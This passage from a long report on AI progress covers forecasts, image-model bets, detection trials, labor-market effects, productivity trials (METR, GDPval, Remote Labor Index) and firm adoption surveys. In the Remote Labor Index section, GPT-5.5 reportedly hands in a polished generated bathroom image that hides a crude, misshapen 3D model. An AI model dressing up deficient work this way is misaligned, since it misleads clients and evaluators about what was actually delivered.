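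Most of the 722 manuscripts have had much less scrutiny. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company revised another 14. Those 17 papers are about 2.4% of the collection, but this isn't an error rate, because although many of the papers have Lean proofs, others have no formal check and may contain mistakes that nobody has looked for yet. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia.

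On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster published their own Navier–Stokes result, which is stronger than OpenAI's because nothing pushes the fluid from outside. Their argument depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released when Hindustan Times reported the result, so outsiders couldn't check all of it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk, the institute will consider awarding the prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. A forecasting question that depends on the prize could therefore stay open until late 2028 or beyond, even if the proof is correct.

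## Images, video, voice and music

Software can test code and check formal proofs, but people have to judge pictures and songs. The usual tests are bets with an agreed judge, votes between two pieces, and blinded trials in which people try to tell AI work from human work. Because votes measure preference and blinded trials measure detection, a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Forecasts for songs, books, voices and video

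The AI Impacts surveys have included questions about media since 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues give the 2016 answers as waiting times, which the table converts to calendar years. As in the earlier table of milestones, "by 2033" means within ten years, and the statuses are judgements.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2023 | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a text aloud so that an expert listener can't tell it from a voice actor | 2025 | By 2033 | Disputed |
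| Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | By 2028 | Disputed |
| Produce a finished song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | By 2033 | Disputed |
| Turn a short video into a realistic one from a very different angle | 2028 | By 2033 | Disputed |
| Write a story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | About 2030 | Not shown |

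Researchers changed their minds most about when AI would write a bestselling book. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first report of the 2016 survey, gave a date of 2049. By 2019, respondents in *Forecasting AI Progress* put the date at 2034. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait then fell by more than half between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This milestone was an exception, as Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 milestones they compared with their 2016 dates had moved later.

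The song and book questions are hard to settle because chart position depends on fame and marketing as well as quality. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, but a few thousand sales can be enough for that. It is also unclear how much of the song a person wrote or selected, whereas the survey question required the system to compose it.

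For books, the best evidence comes from short passages. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models were given only instructions, but preferred the AI passages after the researchers trained a model further on each author's books. The passages were only a few hundred words long, so the result doesn't show that AI can hold a reader's interest for a whole novel.

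The only survey question about making video is also open to interpretation, because its difficulty depends on how much the viewing angle changes. Software can build a three-dimensional model from a video and show the scene from nearby angles, but for a very different angle it would have to convincingly invent things the camera never recorded. The video benchmark in Steinhardt's 2021 contest tested whether systems could recognise actions, not make video. So neither forecast shows whether video generators arrived earlier than specialists expected.

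### Scott Alexander's bet on image models

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to follow complex descriptions within three years. At the time, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 could draw most of the things in a description but often combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to solve such problems, while Vitor thought a real solution would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

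They agreed on five descriptions, including the fox, a cat in a top hat in a factory, and a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025 the best available model would draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for at least three of the descriptions. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory with Google's Imagen. Google didn't allow Imagen to draw people, so he asked for robots instead. He judged that its images matched three descriptions, including one of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, though he admitted the robot was only "sort of an attempt" at a farmer.

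His readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. Only five accepted the best llama, because others doubted that the object near its tail was a bell or attached to it. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

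| Date | Model | Correct descriptions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander reports that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he allowed for the picture's yellow tint when he accepted the basketball as red.

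Surge AI also had 20 workers compare pictures from Imagen and DALL·E 2 without knowing which model had made each one. They preferred Imagen on three descriptions and DALL·E 2 on two. One of those two was the farmer, which Alexander had counted as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL·E 2. The result depended heavily on the judge, even with written terms and the same pictures.

The 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of a win at 90%. Alexander mentions a figure of 62% from prediction markets. Both forecasts were too optimistic, because when Surge AI ran the test again in January 2024, DALL·E 3 fell one description short of winning. The 90% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the 62% forecast 0.38, both worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored.

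That test was close, however. Chen, the founder of Surge AI, reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that nine of the ten cat pictures passed, and he remained confident that a model would win by 2025. Overall, Vitor expected too little of image models. Alexander and the Metaculus forecasters were right about the direction but expected the improvement too soon. Alexander thought the job would take months, but it took more than two years.

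In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, accepts that Alexander won but denies that image models have mastered such descriptions. He says companies could have trained their models on the five descriptions, which had been public for three years. He gave GPT-4o a new one, with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other characters on a stage, and it failed four times in a row. GPT-4o also failed on a harder scene that Alexander invented after winning.

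These failures show that the skill had limits in 2025, but not that GPT-4o had memorised the five scenes. Marcus's new description was much harder because it required unusual numbers of body parts, and he found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL·E 2 at a new description of ordinary difficulty. By April 2026, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car behind them. But one picture is little evidence of how often a model fails. Marcus has predicted that clear failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

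### How selection changes the result

The terms of the bet allowed a model ten attempts at each description. If a model draws a scene correctly one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With a 65% chance on each of the five descriptions, the model has about a 77% chance of getting three or more right. With one picture per description, its chance would be under 1%. The model's result therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the judge sees. In 2022 Parti, another Google model, got two descriptions right within ten pictures and a third on the eleventh.

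Selection matters just as much in blinded trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers correctly identify 70% of human pictures, 50% of the best tenth of AI pictures and 85% of the other AI pictures. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI pictures, viewers would be right 76% of the time if the organiser chose the AI pictures at random, but only 60% if the organiser used the best tenth. The 76% figure describes typical AI pictures, while the 60% figure describes what a skilled user can get by discarding most of them.

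### Blinded trials of pictures, voices and music

In 2024 Alexander asked about 11,000 people whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The median score was 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Professional artists scored 66%. Alexander had picked the AI pictures himself, partly from submissions by skilled users, so the test showed AI at its best. His volunteers were mostly readers of his blog and probably knew more about AI than the average viewer.

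A larger test with a different method gave a similar result. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. Players saw a random selection from a collection of real and AI pictures and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worse on landscapes. Random selection prevented the organisers from showing players only the most deceptive pictures in the collection, but the collection itself may not be typical of what people see online.

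AI voices are similarly hard to detect. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. When they heard a real voice and its AI copy, they thought both came from the same person about 80% of the time. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to match a voice actor by 2025, which looks about right for ordinary listeners. But the survey question specified an expert listener, and copying a short recording of speech is easier than performing a whole audiobook.

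In 2025, the music streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries. Each heard three tracks and had to say which were entirely AI-generated, and 97% failed. The failure rate may be high partly because the test was strict. If people had to be right about all three tracks, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. But 97% is still worse than guessing, which suggests that many people confidently took AI music for human music. Three tracks are too few to represent AI music in general, and Deezer, which markets itself partly on labelling AI music, had an interest in the result.

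None of these tests matches the survey's song milestone, which requires AI to imitate a particular artist well enough to deceive experienced listeners. Fans who know an artist's voice and habits might be much better at spotting an imitation than listeners are at telling an unknown AI singer from an unknown human one.

### Work and pay in the creative trades

Some of the clearest early signs of economic disruption from AI come from online freelancing. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that postings for writing and coding jobs on a large freelancing site fell by 21%, relative to jobs that depend more on manual skills, within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Postings for image work fell by 17% after image generators became available.

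The effect on individual freelancers looks smaller. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, writers and editors on the freelancing site Upwork got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than freelancers whose work was less exposed to AI. Good reviews and a strong record didn't protect them. Both studies cover short commissions that clients can easily cancel or do themselves, so the results may not apply to salaried designers or journalists.

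Surveys of professionals suggest wider losses, but the evidence is weaker. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 members and other writers, illustrators and translators. It found that 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work had more reason to respond, and they couldn't always know why a client had stopped hiring them.

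Translation has a longer record, because usable machine translation came years before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. They estimated that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without Google Translate. The effect was mainly slower job growth over more than a decade. The estimate is uncertain because regions that adopted Google Translate quickly may have differed in other ways.

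AI has quickly changed the supply of stock images and music, but listening, at least on Deezer, has changed much more slowly. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large image marketplace that began to accept AI-generated images. The number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number of artists working without AI fell. Deezer reported in November 2025 that about 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. Such tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, generated by automated accounts to collect royalties.

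AI measurably disrupted freelance writing and illustration within months, so the delay between capability and economic effect was much shorter in these trades than in the economy as a whole. But a fall in commissions doesn't by itself show that output per hour rose.

It is harder to say whether the disruption came sooner than *predicted*, because the AI Impacts questions about songs and books were about feasibility, not income. An economic forecast did come in December 2024, when CISAC, an international body that represents societies of authors and composers, published a study predicting that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC campaigns for creators to be paid when companies train AI on their work, so it had a reason to emphasise the danger. The phrase "at risk" also makes the forecast hard to score, because creators' total revenue could grow even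 if AI took a large share of what they would otherwise have earned.

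## Experiments that measure AI on real work

Falling freelance commissions show that some clients need fewer people, but not how much faster AI makes the people who use it. Researchers have run two kinds of experiment on real work. In the first, a randomized trial, they randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks, and compare the results with and without it. The random choice matters because people who choose to use AI may already have been faster workers. In the second, researchers give an AI system a whole paid task, with instructions and files, and ask professionals to judge the result. This tests whether AI can do the task by itself, but not how much time a person would save by using it.

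### Early trials of writing, customer support and coding

Noy and Zhang reported one of the first randomized trials in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher.

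*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known study of AI in customer support, followed about 5,000 support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The study was not randomized, but workers got the assistant at different times, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, and less experienced workers gained the most.

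In a randomized trial, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server, and those with AI took 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that this task is unlike most programming and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Google used a more realistic task in a randomized trial with 96 of its engineers. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimate that AI cut the time spent on that task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

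Three other studies of programmers' ordinary work, two of them randomized, found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%. They measured output in lines of code, saved changes or changes submitted for review. All three can rise without more work getting done, for example if AI writes longer code for the same purpose.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to avoid artificial tasks and unreliable measures of output. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

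Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, nobody could look more productive with AI just by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Each programmer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between programmers mattered less. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

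Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The average task took two hours.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The raw difference was larger, at 34% more time, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder by the programmers' own estimates. Becker and colleagues adjusted for that to get 19%. Because there were so few programmers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even its lower end is far from any of the forecasts.

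The outside experts had a detailed description of the trial and earned more for a closer forecast. They may have relied on earlier trials, since the 38% or 39% saving they forecast is between Google's 21% and Peng's 56%. If so, they wrongly assumed that results from programmers on unfamiliar tasks would apply to people who knew their projects extremely well. This is a rare clear case of AI's effect on work falling short of a recorded forecast, but it is only one case and concerns an unusual group.

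Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted less than 44% of the code it suggested. The AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well, and some said it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about the project. Becker and colleagues looked for flaws in the trial that could explain the result, such as inexperience with Cursor, but the AI slowed programmers who had used Cursor before about as much as the others. The researchers caution that AI may well save time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

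A tool can also speed up one step a great deal and save little time overall. Suppose a job takes ten hours, three of which go on writing code, and AI halves the time for that step. The saving is

0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15

so the job takes 8.5 hours, or 15% less. If the programmer then spends 45 minutes checking the AI's code, the saving falls to 7.5%. With an hour and a half of checking it disappears, and with two hours the job takes longer than it did without AI. The programmer may still feel faster, because the coding itself went twice as fast.

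### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work on a task for some time without help. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new programmers took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

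METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably added to the problem.

Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. But if she withholds the three tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after she has chosen which tasks to submit.

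The tasks that programmers did submit had other problems. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and programmers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI, so the estimate is not a best guess.

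METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down by 19%, and less than a year later a second found that it sped them up by 18%. The difference may not reflect a real change of that size, because the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly and the tasks and pay had changed. METR believes the improvement is real, mainly because of what programmers said in interviews, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how large it is. The interviews aren't strong evidence either, because programmers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

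METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or randomly assigning each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The second option would stop programmers from picking tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part if they could end up with no AI at all. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, and the people who benefit most from AI are the most likely to stay out.

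### GDPval

OpenAI avoided the problem of reluctant workers by testing AI on its own. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a medical-equipment customer. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

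For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, other people from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, since one model occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model in 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and graders judged its work better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

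Because ties count in AI's favour, a model that equalled a professional would score above 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. If two equally good workers tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that, at least on tasks with complete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out context, as instructions at work often do.

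### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI tested whether AI could complete jobs that clients had paid for. Their study, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), used 240 projects, most of them copies of past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The median price was $200.

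Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed on only 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth less than average and made up 1.2% of the total value. Some systems delivered files that wouldn't open, and one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. AI did better at sound effects, logos and written reports.

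The evaluators' 94% agreement rate is weak evidence that they were reliable. Two people who each accepted 3% of the results at random would also agree 94% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. Mazeika and colleagues checked every result that evaluators had accepted, so the low scores probably include few undeserved passes.

Scores then rose quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed on 15.8% of the projects. By 10 November its successor, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). That is about 99 projects, up from six a year earlier. The next best models were Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

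Part of the rise up to July came from giving the AI systems more time, software and feedback. Early systems had one hour per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that critiqued the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% is harder to explain this way, unless the setup changed again after July.

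AI isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer, even when it can complete a project acceptably. If every Fable 5 attempt had reached the spending limit of $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by its 15.8% acceptance rate), while the freelancers charged $633 on average. The true cost was lower, because the organisers chose the limit so that not too many attempts would reach it. A client could also reduce the cost by using AI only for the kinds of work it does well. But someone still has to check which results are acceptable, and that can be difficult. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tested would have scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people.

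### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so someone who had seen only one of these scores might have greatly overestimated or underestimated how much office work AI could do.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the benchmark | Freelancers had done them for pay |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
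| Usual result | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
| AI passes if | Graders prefer its work or call it a tie | A client would accept it and it is as good as the freelancer's |
| First best score | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The kind of output probably explains most of the difference. Models work best with text, and Brand and Burnham point to their general weakness with images, sound and video. The projects' greater length seems a less likely explanation, since the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects take people longer. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that success falls with task length, which may hold for software but evidently not for freelance work in general.

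The test setup also lowered scores somewhat, since the AI systems couldn't run common professional programs such as Photoshop. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the organisers added software and extended the time limit, so the setup wasn't the main cause of the low scores.

Neither benchmark covers work in general. GDPval includes fewer than 5% of American occupations, according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026). The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, and some programming that evaluators couldn't easily inspect. Both give the AI everything it needs at the start, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from Epoch AI's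 work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Effects beyond the tested tasks

Randomized trials can show that AI caused a change in speed or quality, but only on the tasks in the trial and for people like those who took part. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure such an effect, because nobody does the work both with and without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time professionals might save if they tried AI first and did the work themselves when it failed. But they didn't time anyone working this way, and METR's first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong.

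Wan and colleagues used a language model to simulate workers in every American occupation, and estimated that AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. They stress that time savings do not guarantee higher productivity or job losses.

All these experiments also keep the job fixed. In the imaginary bank described earlier, faster coding raised output only after managers had reorganised testing and approval, and a trial of two-hour tasks would end long before that. The experiments also leave out new products. A small shop that could never afford an animated advertisement might order one if AI made it for $20, but the Remote Labor Index contains only work that someone was already willing to pay for at human prices.

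Trials also can't detect market effects, because people with and without AI sell their work in the same market and face the same prices. An illustrator who works twice as fast as the others in a trial can take on more commissions and earn more. But if every illustrator speeds up that much, prices may fall until clients get most of the benefit, and some illustrators may leave the trade. Such changes, including the shifts in demand for freelancers described in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, show up only in records of real hiring and spending.

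## Use, jobs and output in firms

AI can change what a firm produces or whom it hires only if people there use it. American surveys from late 2025 put AI use anywhere from 18% to 78%, partly because some count firms and others count workers.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had recently used AI in "producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, a gain of 68%, to just under 10%. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and by the end of the year about 18% of firms said yes, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026).

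Much of that jump came from a change in the question's wording. Among manufacturers, the reported share rose from under 5% to over 12% with the new question, since a factory that used AI only to write advertisements could now answer yes. Joining the two series therefore greatly overstates growth in late 2025. On the new question, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026.

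The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and over these short periods they have taken it up at roughly the pace they expected. At the start of 2025 about 9% expected to be using AI in six months, and by the end of June about 9% were. Around the start of 2026 the expected share was 22%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. By early May, with some of the six months still to run, the actual share had reached 20% at most.

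| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (old Census question) | September 2025 | Just under 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function (new Census question) | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their work | November 2025 | 41% |
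| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Working hours that involve generative AI | Mid-2025 | 5.7% |

The 41% comes from a regular survey of individuals by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, and was up from 31% a year earlier. The 78% comes from a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

Firm size explains part of the spread. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56% of workers and are the heaviest users of AI. In a hypothetical group of ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and one has 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 400 of its staff use it, then 10% of firms and 40% of workers use AI, while 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

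Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree, but they can't be the only one. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure only to 32%, far below the 78% that executives report on a similar measure. It is even below the 41% of workers who say they use generative AI at work, although the share of workers in firms that use AI should be at least as high as the share who use it at work themselves. Some people who answer for firms must therefore be unaware of what their colleagues do, or not think that drafting an email with ChatGPT counts. About one in ten Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may overstate use, because they can feel pressure to say that they are using AI.

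The share of working hours that involve AI is a better guide to its likely economic effects than any of these measures. Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI was involved in 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, according to Mint. Between 31% and 41% of workers were using it by then, so the average user spent roughly 14% to 18% of working hours with it. Only 12% of workers used it every day in November 2025. Firms also tend to use AI narrowly. In the Census working paper, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

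### From code to finished software

Programmers use AI more heavily than most workers, and their work leaves a detailed record. They save changes in small batches called commits, then submit finished work as a pull request, which a colleague normally checks before merging it into the main code. The project periodically publishes a new version, called a release. Researchers can count commits, pull requests and releases to see how much of a gain at one stage carries over to the next.

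He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the records of an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its goal in the tenth month.

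AI's share of the increase is harder to establish. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept rising with use. In their preferred estimate, AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026, and changes that affected the whole company accounted for the rest of the increase. Two stricter methods put the average effect after adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that builds up over time. But developers who are getting more done may also use more AI, and the models improved over the same months, so practice with AI may not explain why output grew with use.

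A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the number. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller ones. They worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He et al. take this as evidence against gaming the target, but it doesn't show that the extra code was useful.

Human reviewers didn't keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many in total, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, but that measure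 would miss faults that take a long time to appear.

The company was also an unusually good place to use AI. It put no limit on spending, and by April 2026 it was paying $856 a month per developer for its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022, but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The smaller gain in older projects fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the projects were also large and long-established. He and his colleagues regard their result as an upper limit rather than a typical case.

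Their study ends when a change joins the company's code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens after that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, because many who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. The table gives the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the person, and autonomous agents work on a task alone.

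| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Demirer and colleagues summarise these results as a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. The 180% is the sum of three separate effects on commits; nobody measured the same people before and after adopting all three tools. The 30% covers only the first two tools, because an autonomous agent can't publish a release. For those two tools alone, the rise in commits is 145%, so the gap between commits and releases is a little smaller on a like-for-like basis, but still very large.

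The gain shrinks at different points for different tools. With autocomplete, most of the increase in commits had disappeared by the pull-request stage. With interactive agents, more than half of the increase remained at that stage, but it then fell away before release, when people have to review, test and package the software. As the tools have improved, the point where human work slows the process has moved closer to the finished product. The steepest fall, from lines of code to files, may be partly because AI writes wordier code.

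The release figure differs by tool. Developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for users of OpenAI's and GitHub's interactive agents were close to zero. This may be because Claude Code's users were more skilled. Counting releases also misses any growth in what each one contains. And people often adopt a new tool when they start a big project, so some of the measured increase in output may come from the project rather than the tool. When Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI, they found a lasting 23% rise in commits, though this is far below the 109% for interactive agents.

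These are effects on people who chose to adopt the tools, and the average across all programmers could be much lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

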